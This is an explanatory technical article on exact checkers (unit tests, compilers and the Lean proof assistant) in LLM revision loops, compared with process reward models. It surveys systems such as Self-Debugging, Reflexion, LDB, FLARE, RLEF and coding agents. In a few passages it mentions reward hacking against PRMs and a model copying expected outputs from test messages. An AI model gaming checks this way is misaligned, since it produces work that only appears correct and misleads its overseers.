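# Executable tests and proof assistants as exact checkers in revision loops

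## What is an exact checker, and what is it meant to replace?

An exact checker is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by fixed rules. Compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run, are exact checkers because they reject code that breaks the rules of the language. Other exact checkers include test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs, and proof assistants such as Lean, in which people and language models write mathematical proofs as code. All of these are older than language models, but they are now also used in a loop where a model writes an answer, the checker returns a verdict and usually some messages, and the model revises. A checker is exact only relative to a specification, meaning the tests, types or formal statement that define what a correct answer must do, and somebody has to write that specification.

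The main alternative to an exact checker is to train a second model to do the checking. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. PRMs work on ordinary prose, where no compiler exists, but their scores are predictions and can be wrong. How much of a PRM's job an exact checker can take over depends on the kind of reasoning and on what the checker's result proves.

### The revision loop

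Write $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the model's attempt number $t$, and $V$ for the checker. One turn of the loop is

$$f_t = V(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x, y_t, f_t).$$

Here $f_t$ is the feedback and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible next attempts. The "∼" means that the next attempt is sampled from that distribution. The loop ends when $V$ accepts an attempt or the budget runs out.

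*OProver* (2026), a system for proving theorems in Lean, follows this scheme closely. In each round the model receives the theorem, its last failed proof, Lean's raw error text, and some verified proofs of similar theorems. Older failures are dropped, which keeps the input short. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model every earlier attempt with its feedback; selecting only some of that history did no better than keeping it all. *VeriLogic* (2026) reduces Lean's response to one of three values (success, progress, error), where "progress" means an incomplete proof that the model can still build on, and allows three repairs after the first attempt.

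The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) traces it to techniques in which the faults an external checker finds in one candidate program guide the search for the next.

The obvious rival to revising is resampling: draw a fresh attempt and don't show the model its earlier failures. The usual yardstick for resampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts and looking gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead draws a larger number $n$ (200 in that paper), counts the $c$ attempts that pass the tests, and computes

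$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 10 attempts of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is about 53%. So a revision loop that spends three attempts has to beat 53% to be worth anything, and comparing it with 20% would flatter it. Resampling needs a checker too, of course, since something has to recognise the attempt that worked.

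### Outcome supervision, process supervision and PRMs

Outcome supervision judges only the final result of a solution, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the difference as two functions. For a task $x$ and a solution $y$ with steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, an outcome reward model (ORM) computes one number, $p = \text{ORM}(x, y)$, the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) computes a number for each step given the steps before it, $p_t = \text{PRM}(x, s_{1:t-1}, s_t)$.

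The classic demonstration is by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers at OpenAI's request went through solutions that a model had written to problems from MATH, a dataset of hard mathematics questions, and marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. They produced about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. The supervision covered each solution only up to its first mistake. The PRM learned to predict the labels, and a solution's overall score was the product of its step probabilities, which is the PRM's estimate that every step is correct. (Ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60, so a long solution pays for its length.)

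Lightman and colleagues then generated many solutions to each test problem and used the PRM to pick one. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH. The PRM beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The two reward models were trained on different data, which could explain some of the gap between them, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Earlier work on grade-school mathematics had found little difference in final performance between process and outcome supervision, so the advantage may depend on how hard the problems are.

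Step labels are useful because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which an outcome label then rewards. But step labels are expensive. A program can compare final answers in MATH with a key, whereas Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate judgments of the steps.

Later researchers found several ways to label steps automatically. The best known, Math-Shepherd, has the model finish the solution several times from each step and measures how often it reaches the known answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight such completions, or rollouts, per step, so if six reach the right answer, the estimated chance of success from that step is 0.75. A wrong step can still get a good label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step can get a poor one if the rest of the solution is difficult. Gadetsky, Kodryan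 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses "PRM" both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the solution will end well. An exact checker can at best settle whether a step is correct.

Other methods drop the separate labelling stage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives an implicit step reward from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on attempts by the policy, the model being trained. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judging model only for correctly judging whether the whole solution is right. This training is expected to improve the step judgments too, because a judge that reasons correctly through the steps should judge the outcome correctly more often.

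Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without known answers. They insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of many solutions, measure the probability a language model assigns to each mark, and use these probabilities to train the PRM to predict the most plausible position of the first error. Their PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same base model judging each solution separately.

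So human labels are no longer the bottleneck they were in 2023, but unreliable labels still limit PRMs, at least in part. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites comparisons in which automatic step labels did worse than labels from humans or a language model, although keeping only the labels on which several methods agree can help. Even with good labels, a PRM is still a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists its weaknesses as bias, a mismatch between the solutions in its training data and the ones it meets later, and reward hacking, where a policy learns to produce whatever scores well without reasoning any better. Gadetsky and colleagues saw less reward hacking with their unsupervised PRM than with a supervised one, but they did not eliminate it.

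This is the main argument for exact checks on steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, with a check that follows mechanically from the declared type of an operation. The mechanical check needs no step labels, and a policy can't talk it round with a persuasive-looking step. (It can still satisfy a badly written specification.)

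### Why not let the model check itself?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a commonsense quiz fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

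Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these to the answer key. When the experimenter used the key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. Without the key, the models could not judge their own answers well enough to stop at the right point. GPT-3.5 left about three quarters of its GSM8K answers unchanged, and when it did change one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The number of responses also mattered. With nine responses each, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%.

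A revision loop shouldn't assume an answer key when its purpose is to find the answer. In code and formal proof, executable tests and proof assistants can legitimately replace the key. Even using the checker only to decide when to stop helps, because once it accepts a correct answer, the model can't revise that answer into a wrong one.

Those results came from 2023 models, and the flat "cannot" now looks too strong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on a range of tasks and found that self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The gains were very uneven, and were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find, but a proposed set is easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7% on these problems, and no model changed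 a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On the multiple-choice part of a harder reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so revision produced no net gain.

Tu and colleagues compared sources of feedback directly, on models of the GPT-5 generation. The table gives average accuracy.

| Tasks | No feedback | Model's own critique | Outside signal |
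|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 66.4% | 73.4% | 75.0% (results of public tests) |
| Other tasks, such as mathematics | 62.5% | 67.1% | 75.1% (whether the answer is correct) |

On coding, self-critique captured most of the benefit of running the tests, which is surprising given the 2023 results. On the other tasks, outside feedback helped much more than self-critique, but it again came from the answer key, which Tu and colleagues include as an upper bound. The study reports each model's best score within 20 rounds, and picking the best round requires knowing the answers, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. A check that always returned "correct" or always returned "incorrect" lowered scores on a competition mathematics benchmark by 7.6% on average.

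The evidence now fits the narrower claim that models revise answers well when they can check them well. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising answers relies on an external signal, such as running the code or calling a solver. They rank signals from formal verifiers at the top to unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated improvement roughly follows this ranking.

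### Tests, compilers and types

A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a sorting function, a test might pass in the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. The older method was to compare the program's text with a reference solution, which makes little sense when many different programs do the same thing.

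A failed test shows an input and the wrong output it produced, but not where in the program the fault lies, although a crash often leaves a trace of the lines that were running. A passed test doesn't show that the program works on other inputs. For example, a "sorting function" that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes the test above.

Before a program runs, a compiler checks that the code is well formed and, in many languages, that its types fit, which rules out errors such as dividing a list by a word. Unlike testing, which samples inputs, type checking covers every path through the code. But the property it checks is usually weak. A sorting function that returns its input unchanged still passes, because it takes a list and returns a list. When a compiler rejects a program, it normally gives a line number and a reason.

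### Lean: tactics, proof states and the kernel

Lean's types are expressive enough to state theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains that a proposition in Lean is a type and that a proof is a term, a piece of code, belonging to that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type.

Few people want to write such terms by hand, so most write tactics instead. A tactic is a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals, or fails. The proof state at any point consists of the goals still open and the facts available there. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

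Suppose the task is to prove "q and p" in Lean from `h`, the hypothesis "p and q". The proof state starts with one goal. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, q and p. Then `exact h.2` closes the first goal with the second half of `h`, and `exact h.1` closes the other. If a model writes `exact h.1` where `exact h.2` belongs, Lean rejects the proof, even though the theorem is true and the plan is sound. It reports a type mismatch at that tactic because the term proves p and the goal is q.

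The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how a stage called elaboration runs the tactics and translates the result into a term in a much simpler core language. Elaboration also records the proof state at each point in a side table, so other software can read what was left to prove and where. The kernel, a small program, then checks the finished term against the rules of the logic. Tactics can be complex and even buggy, because the kernel rejects any bad term they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for isolating a small kernel. Programmers have also written independent kernels that can recheck the same term.

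Elaboration can check individual steps of a proof as well as the whole. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, note that a tactic without an error in Lean's log is locally sound even if the proof is unfinished. This check requires no learned model and is the closest thing an exact checker offers to a PRM's score, though a sound step can still be useless.

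### What a verdict proves

In his 1972 Turing Lecture, Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A proof checker can confirm the absence of bugs relative to a specification, but when it rejects a proof, that doesn't show the program has a bug.

| Checker | What acceptance proves | What rejection proves | Where it points |
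|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The program is right on the inputs tried | The program is wrong, if the test is right | The whole program, with a failing input |
| Compiler or type checker | The code obeys the language's rules | The code as written breaks a rule; the method may be sound | A line |
| Lean | The formal statement holds, given its definitions and axioms | This proof fails; the statement may be true and the idea good | A tactic, with the proof state |
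| PRM, for comparison | Nothing; the score is a prediction | Nothing; the score is a prediction | A step |

The asymmetry arises because tests and proof assistants check different kinds of claim. "This program is correct" is a claim about every input, so a single failing input refutes it, but passing tests can't establish it unless they cover every input. "This statement is provable" is a claim that at least one proof exists, so one valid proof establishes it, and failed attempts don't refute it. To show in Lean that a statement is false, a model has to prove its negation, which is a separate task that it may also fail.

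Even a failed test or an accepted proof is conclusive only relative to the specification. A failed test shows that the program is wrong only if the expected output is right. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean checks only the first, so it accepts a valid proof even when the theorem is the wrong statement.

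When a program fails a test in a revision loop, the model has to change the program, and the only uncertainty is where. But when Lean rejects a proof, the proof may need only a different lemma name, or its whole approach may be unworkable, and Lean returns the same verdict in both cases.

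## How does running code tell a model what to fix?

Running a program produces facts that a model can't reliably work out by reading the code, such as which inputs fail and what the program outputs. A revision loop for code feeds these facts back to the model. The model generates a program, a compiler or interpreter checks that the code is well formed, and a script runs the tests and collects any errors. In many systems, the model then explains what went wrong before it revises the program.

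Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The code compiles, and the test `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` passes. But `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` fails because the function returns 3. (Python counts list positions from 0, so position 2 holds the third element.) The script sends back the failing call, the expected value and the actual value. The model works out that a list of even length has two middle elements, whose average is the median, and revises:

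```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return xs[n // 2]
    return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

Both tests now pass, and the loop stops.

### Kinds of feedback

The script could have returned less or more than this. The table shows what each kind of feedback would contain for the first version of the function.

| Feedback | Content for the first median function |
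|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A test failed |
| Compiler error | Nothing, since the code is well formed |
| Failing test | `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returned 3 instead of 2.5 |
| Execution trace | The values along the way: `xs` is `[1, 2, 3, 4]` after sorting, and the function returns the element at position 2 |
| The model's own explanation | "An even-length list has two middle elements, and the function returns only the upper one" |

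Only the explanation describes the mistake, but because the model wrote it, it is also the only entry that can be false.

Compiler errors seem to be the easiest to repair. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) covers Java programs with deliberately inserted errors. Among the 50 programs that didn't compile, the first repair succeeded for 94% with the compiler's messages, 92% with simple feedback, and 78% with human feedback. The gap between 94% and 92% is a single program. Most of the errors were syntax errors, which a model can often spot without help.

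Wrong behaviour is harder to fix. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark for code repair, the first repair succeeded 57.9% of the time with test feedback. Advice from a model that had access to the correct solution raised this only to 62.9%, and a mixture of feedback types raised it to 63.6%. In one of the benchmark's examples, the compiler feedback listed unused arguments, and the model dealt with those but didn't fix the real mistake.

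### Self-Debugging and Reflexion

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for these loops. The first is Self-Debugging, which Chen, Lin and colleagues describe in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2024). It needs no extra training, because the prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging for the model to imitate. In each turn the model writes a program and explains it line by line, as programmers do in rubber-duck debugging to find their mistakes. The model then receives feedback on whether the program is correct, which comes from unit tests if the task has any and otherwise from the model's own judgment. The loop ends when the feedback reports success or after ten turns, though most successful repairs took no more than three. Self-Debugging has no separate memory, so it adds each explanation, feedback message and revised program to the prompt.

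One of the paper's examples is a function, translated from C++ to Python, that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial. Dividing the whole numbers 9 by 5 gives 1 in C++ but 1.8 in Python. The correct test result was 1, but the Python function returned 1.8, and the model replaced `/` with `//`, Python's whole-number division.

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on two sets of problems. In the first, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python and sees all ten tests for each function. The second, MBPP, contains basic Python exercises, and the model sees one of the three tests for each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 and by Codex, an older OpenAI model for code.

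| Feedback | Translation, Codex | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Only that the program is wrong | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Results of the failed test | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and an explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test results and a trace written by the model | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

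Most of the improvement came from running the tests, and explanations added at most 1.6 points. Even feedback saying only that the program is wrong depends on execution, because the tests determine when the model receives it. When the loop ran no tests, GPT-4's best translation score was 78.4%, barely above its first attempt. The translation scores may be somewhat inflated, because the same tests guided the revisions and graded the results.

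*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other system, keeps a memory of lessons and divides the work among three roles. The Actor writes the program, and the Evaluator scores it by running up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself. If the score is too low, a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and its result and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The Actor reads the stored notes before its next attempt. The memory generally holds one to three notes, but only one for programming.

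With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5% to 15.0%. But on MBPP it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, because wrong programs too often passed the tests the model had written.

Shinn and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full system solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it dropped to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Huang and colleagues found the same failure in self-correction without outside information. The gap between 60% and 68% is only four problems, so this is weak evidence that reflection is essential, and the Self-Debugging results suggest that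 reflection matters less than the tests.

An explanation also helps more when it is correct. Song, Raiman and Catanzaro (2024), in *Effective Large Language Model Debugging with Best-first Tree Search*, had GPT-4 judge whether explanations of bugs were correct. On HumanEval, repairs based on correct explanations succeeded 57% of the time, against 20% for incorrect ones. On APPS, a harder set of problems, the figures were 46% and 8%. Some of this gap probably arises because bugs that are easy to describe are often easy to fix. Their system samples five explanations of the same bug, writes a repair from each, and keeps the repair that passes the most tests, so no one has to judge the explanations.

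### Why a failing test seldom locates the fault

If a test called `median([])`, Python would stop with an error that shows the line where the function tried to read from an empty list. Returning 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` breaks no rule of Python, so the function runs to the end and the test fails afterward. Wherever the fault is, the error points to the assertion, the line in the test that compares the result with 2.5.

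Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain the difference with a standard model from software testing. For a fault to cause a visible failure, the program must run the faulty line, the line must produce a wrong value, and that value must reach the output. The last line of the first median function also runs on `[3, 1, 2]`, but there it produces the right value. A crash usually occurs near the point where something first goes wrong. An assertion fails only after the wrong value has reached the output, which in a long program may be many lines later.

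They also put the problem in terms of information. Let $L$ be the faulty line, and assume there is only one. If it could equally well be any of $n$ lines, finding it takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which is 5 bits for a program of 32 lines. Write $I(L; o)$ for the number of bits by which an observation $o$ reduces the uncertainty about $L$. For the pass/fail verdict $b$, the output $y$ and the full trace $\tau$,

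$$I(L; b) \le I(L; y) \le I(L; \tau).$$

This holds because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, and each step can lose information but cannot add any. A verdict carries at most 1 bit and usually far less. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is right, finding it takes about 10 bits. A failed edit rules out only itself, which provides about 0.0014 bits. A model that gets only verdicts therefore has to rely mostly on prior knowledge of how programs go wrong.

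These inequalities put an upper limit on what a model could learn from the feedback. It may learn less, and a long trace may even distract it. But the failures that remain after repair fit the argument. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, up to five repair attempts per problem. Failed assertions made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, and 93% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. On HumanEval, all 40 remaining failures were failed assertions.

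On the BigCodeBench tasks that the ordinary loop had failed to solve, the models also got stuck, resubmitting exactly the same code in 28% of repair attempts. When Adnan and Kuhn reran the loop with each variable's actual values written as comments beside the lines that produced them, the share fell to 8%. Changing the code doesn't necessarily improve it, though, and adding the values brought no gain on LiveCodeBench.

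### Checking values block by block

In Self-Debugging, the model writes the trace itself by predicting how the program would run. A model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time has only about a 36% chance of simulating 50 steps without an error.

LDB, which Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) present in *Debug like a Human*, records the real values instead. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to end without branching. LDB runs the program on a failing test and saves the variables' values after each block. It then shows the model the blocks with the values before and after each one, and has the model judge whether each block is correct and explain why. If the trace is too long for the prompt, LDB samples some of the blocks. The model uses its judgments to rewrite the program, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

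In one HumanEval problem, a function has to check that a list is in ascending order and that no number appears more than twice. The model's program rejected any number that appeared more than once. Working through a failing test, LDB's model approved the first five blocks, which dealt with the ordering. It marked the sixth as wrong and proposed changing `> 1` to `> 2`. (The first median function is a single block, so LDB would have nothing to divide.)

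With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the HumanEval score from 73.8% to 82.9%. Its largest gain was 9.8 points, with CodeLlama on the translation problems. Self-Debugging achieved most of this improvement without real traces. With GPT-3.5, it reached 81.1% on HumanEval, three problems fewer than LDB, and the margins on the other two benchmarks were similar. Zhong and colleagues also tried dividing programs into single lines and whole functions. Blocks were the most accurate and the most efficient, perhaps because a single line often makes little sense alone and a whole function leaves out too much detail.

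LDB closely resembles process supervision, with blocks of code in place of reasoning steps. Running the code gives exact variable values along the way and an exact check of the final result. But the test specifies only what the function should return, not what a variable should hold halfway through. The model therefore has to judge from the values whether each block is correct, and it can be wrong.

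### Learning where bugs tend to be

*FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection with a small trained model. It builds on the observation that language models tend to be less confident when they write buggy code. The small model takes as input the program and the probability that the language model gave to each token, such as a name or an operator. It scores how suspicious each token is, and each line gets the score of its most suspicious token. It was trained on about 10,500 faulty programs by 11 language models, with the first faulty token marked in each.

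When a program fails its visible tests, FLARE picks the $k$ most suspicious lines. For each line, it gives the language model the task, the program, the test results and that line, and asks for a revised program. It runs all $k$ revisions and continues from the one that passes the most tests, for up to five rounds.

Yao and colleagues marked the faulty lines in 100 failed LiveCodeBench programs by hand. FLARE ranked the faulty line first in 67% of the programs and in its top ten in 89%. A language model that was simply asked to find the line succeeded in 51%. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with one revision per round.

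| Feedback in the prompt | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Suspicious line only | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Test results only | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

Knowing where to look and knowing what went wrong each help, and they help more when combined. With ten revisions per round, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 58.9% to 89.7% on LiveCodeBench, though some of that gain comes from the extra attempts. FLARE also needs the language model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

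The diagnostic model is close to a PRM for code and was trained on labels of the first error, much as the PRM of Lightman and colleagues was. A bad score does less damage here, though, because if FLARE flags the wrong line, it wastes a revision, but the tests still determine which program is kept.

Better localization also has limits, because when the whole approach is wrong, no single line is at fault. Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that were still wrong at the end. In 253 of them, the language model couldn't do the reasoning the problem required, for example because the solution needed a different algorithm. In another 88, it had misunderstood the task. The remaining 77 involved long chains of changing values, where fixing one step broke a later one.

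### Training a model to use the feedback

All of these systems use the language model as it is, but RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback) trains the model to make better use of error messages. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model gets three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it sees the results of the public tests and tries again. When it passes the public tests or runs out of attempts, its last program also has to pass private tests, whose results the model never sees. Without the private tests, the model could learn to copy the expected outputs from the error messages into its next program.

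The reward for the response at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the end, if all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{at the end, if any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the response contains no valid code} \end{cases}$$

and the training maximises the sum over turns of

$$R_t = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid c_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid c_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the response, $c_t$ is the conversation up to that point, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the original model. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

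This is almost pure outcome supervision, since no reward depends on whether an intermediate program was a good step towards the solution. To assign credit to individual responses, RLEF uses a value function, a learned model that predicts the final reward from the conversation so far, and reinforces responses that lead to more reward than predicted. The value function is only an aid to training, and the tests alone determine what counts as success.

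Training with feedback raised the share of test problems that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved within three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's share from 10.5% to 16.0%. Before training, revising hardly beat three independent attempts, and the models often repeated the same program even when the feedback pointed out the error. Fine-tuning the larger model on successful conversations instead left it at 27.2%. Reinforcement learning on single attempts raised it to 32.9% when the model was then given three attempts, so practice with feedback accounts for a good part of the gain. The models also improved on easier benchmarks with a different feedback format. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the larger model improved from 75.0% to 80.4%.

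To check whether the trained models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, but the chance that at least one of ten conversations ended in a correct program fell only slightly. This suggests that the models had also learned to try more varied programs regardless of the feedback.

### Coding agents on whole repositories

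Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex apply the loop to a repository, the full set of files in a software project. The agent is a language model that can search and edit files and run commands. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual cycle as inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising.

The main difference from the median example is that the agent often starts with a bug report in ordinary language instead of a failing test, and has to write a test that reproduces the bug. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, point out that such a test can fail for the wrong reason, because it doesn't compile or because something is missing from the environment. Passing tests can also help the agent locate the relevant code. IssueExec, one of the systems they survey,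 does this by running existing tests related to the report and using their traces. After the patch, the agent also has to rerun older tests, since a repair can break something elsewhere. Developers now write this routine into reusable instructions called skills, but Liang and colleagues note that having an instruction doesn't show that the agent follows it.

Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for one agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for another with Claude Sonnet 4. Later runs in a task succeeded more often than early ones, as one would expect if the patches were improving.

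They then tested whether the agents needed to run code at all. They gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to Codex with GPT-5.2, with and without permission to run the project's code. In the restricted version, they also left out the libraries the project needed, so an agent that ignored the ban learned nothing from trying to run the code. The ban lowered the share of solved tasks by only 1.25 points on average, or about five out of 400 attempts across the two agents, which is not statistically significant. Under the ban, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long.

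One possible explanation for this surprising result is that the models had seen the fixes in their training data. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenCode, an open-source agent, and an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model's training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, one of the two versions of SWE-bench they used. It solved 10% of the tasks either way. But the fixes are older than the benchmark, so the model may still have seen them, and a difference would be hard to detect when so few tasks are solved.

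Records of individual runs give a more direct explanation. Claude Code and Codex edited the right file more than 95% of the time even when they couldn't run anything, and between 54% and 66% of their attempts involved a single edit, so there was usually no revision for feedback to guide. Fewer than half of Claude Code's runs to reproduce a bug produced anything useful for finding it. When the agents ran tests and still failed the task, the patch had passed the agent's own tests in at least 81% of cases, so there was no error message to send back.

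## How does a proof assistant tell a model what to fix?

The proof assistant Lean checks a proof one tactic at a time, so it can point to the tactic that failed and show what was left to prove at that step. A failed unit test shows that a program gives a wrong result for some input, but the model has to find the fault itself.

*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) shows how GPT-4 used such responses to prove that the square of an even number is even. The hypothesis `h` is `x % 2 = 0`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The goal is `x * x % 2 = 0`.

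| Current goal | Tactic | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| `x * x % 2 = 0` | `rw h`, which replaces `x % 2` with 0 | Error: the goal contains no `x % 2` |
| `x * x % 2 = 0` | `apply nat.mul_mod_right`, a lemma about multiples | Error: the lemma doesn't match the goal |
| `x * x % 2 = 0` | `rw nat.mul_mod`, a rule for remainders of products | New goal: `x % 2 * (x % 2) % 2 = 0` |
| `x % 2 * (x % 2) % 2 = 0` | `rw h` | Accepted |

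Lean parses `x * x % 2` as `(x * x) % 2`, so at first there is no `x % 2` to replace using the hypothesis. The rewrite in the third row introduces `x % 2`, so the tactic that failed at the start now works.

### What Lean returns

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-search system that extracts the verdict, the error messages with their line numbers, and any open goals from Lean's output. The system can also resubmit only the part of a failed proof that comes before the first error. If Lean accepts that part, its steps are sound, and Lean reports the goal that remains. When every tactic runs but some goals stay open, VERITAS treats the attempt as a verified partial proof rather than a failure.

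The table shows how often the main kinds of report occurred on theorems that two models had failed to prove in five attempts. A theorem can count in several rows because its attempts can fail in different ways. The repairs are those that *OProver* lists as typical in its own revision loop.

| Lean's report | Typical repair | Claude Haiku 5.5 (69 theorems) | GPT-6 Luna (95 theorems) |
|---|---|---|---|
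| An automatic tactic can't prove an arithmetic step | Derive the missing facts first | 46 | 45 |
| Every tactic ran, but goals remain | Add the missing cases or intermediate facts | 41 | 56 |
| Unknown lemma name | Use a lemma that exists | 14 | 11 |
| Type mismatch, such as a natural number in place of a real one | Convert or rewrite the term | 13 | 18 |

The error message for an unknown name or a type mismatch comes close to specifying the repair. Arithmetic failures are harder to interpret. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. If it finds none, the step may be false, or it may be true but need facts that `linarith` doesn't have. Lean gives the model the position of the failure in both cases but can't distinguish between them.

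### Early loops: COPRA and Baldur

Systems differ in how much the model writes before Lean checks it. The model can write one tactic, see the new proof state and continue from there. It can write a whole proof and revise it after reading the errors. Or it can write an outline made of lemmas and prove each lemma separately.

COPRA, the system in the even-number example, works one tactic at a time. Its prompt to GPT-4 contains the current proof state, the tactics that led there, the last error message, and the tactics known to fail in this state. After a few failed attempts, COPRA backtracks to an earlier state.

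COPRA also rejects some tactics that Lean accepts, because a valid tactic can lead in a circle. It treats a proof state $O$ as a set of pairs $(g, h)$, each with a goal $g$ and the set of facts $h$ available for proving it. A new state $O'$ counts as no progress if, for some earlier state $O''$ on the current path,

$$\forall (g, h'') \in O'' \;\; \exists (g, h') \in O' : \; h' \subseteq h''.$$

This means that every earlier goal is still there, with no new facts to help prove it. This check of progress is exact but weak. It only tests whether goals are equal, so a tactic that turns a manageable goal into a much harder one passes.

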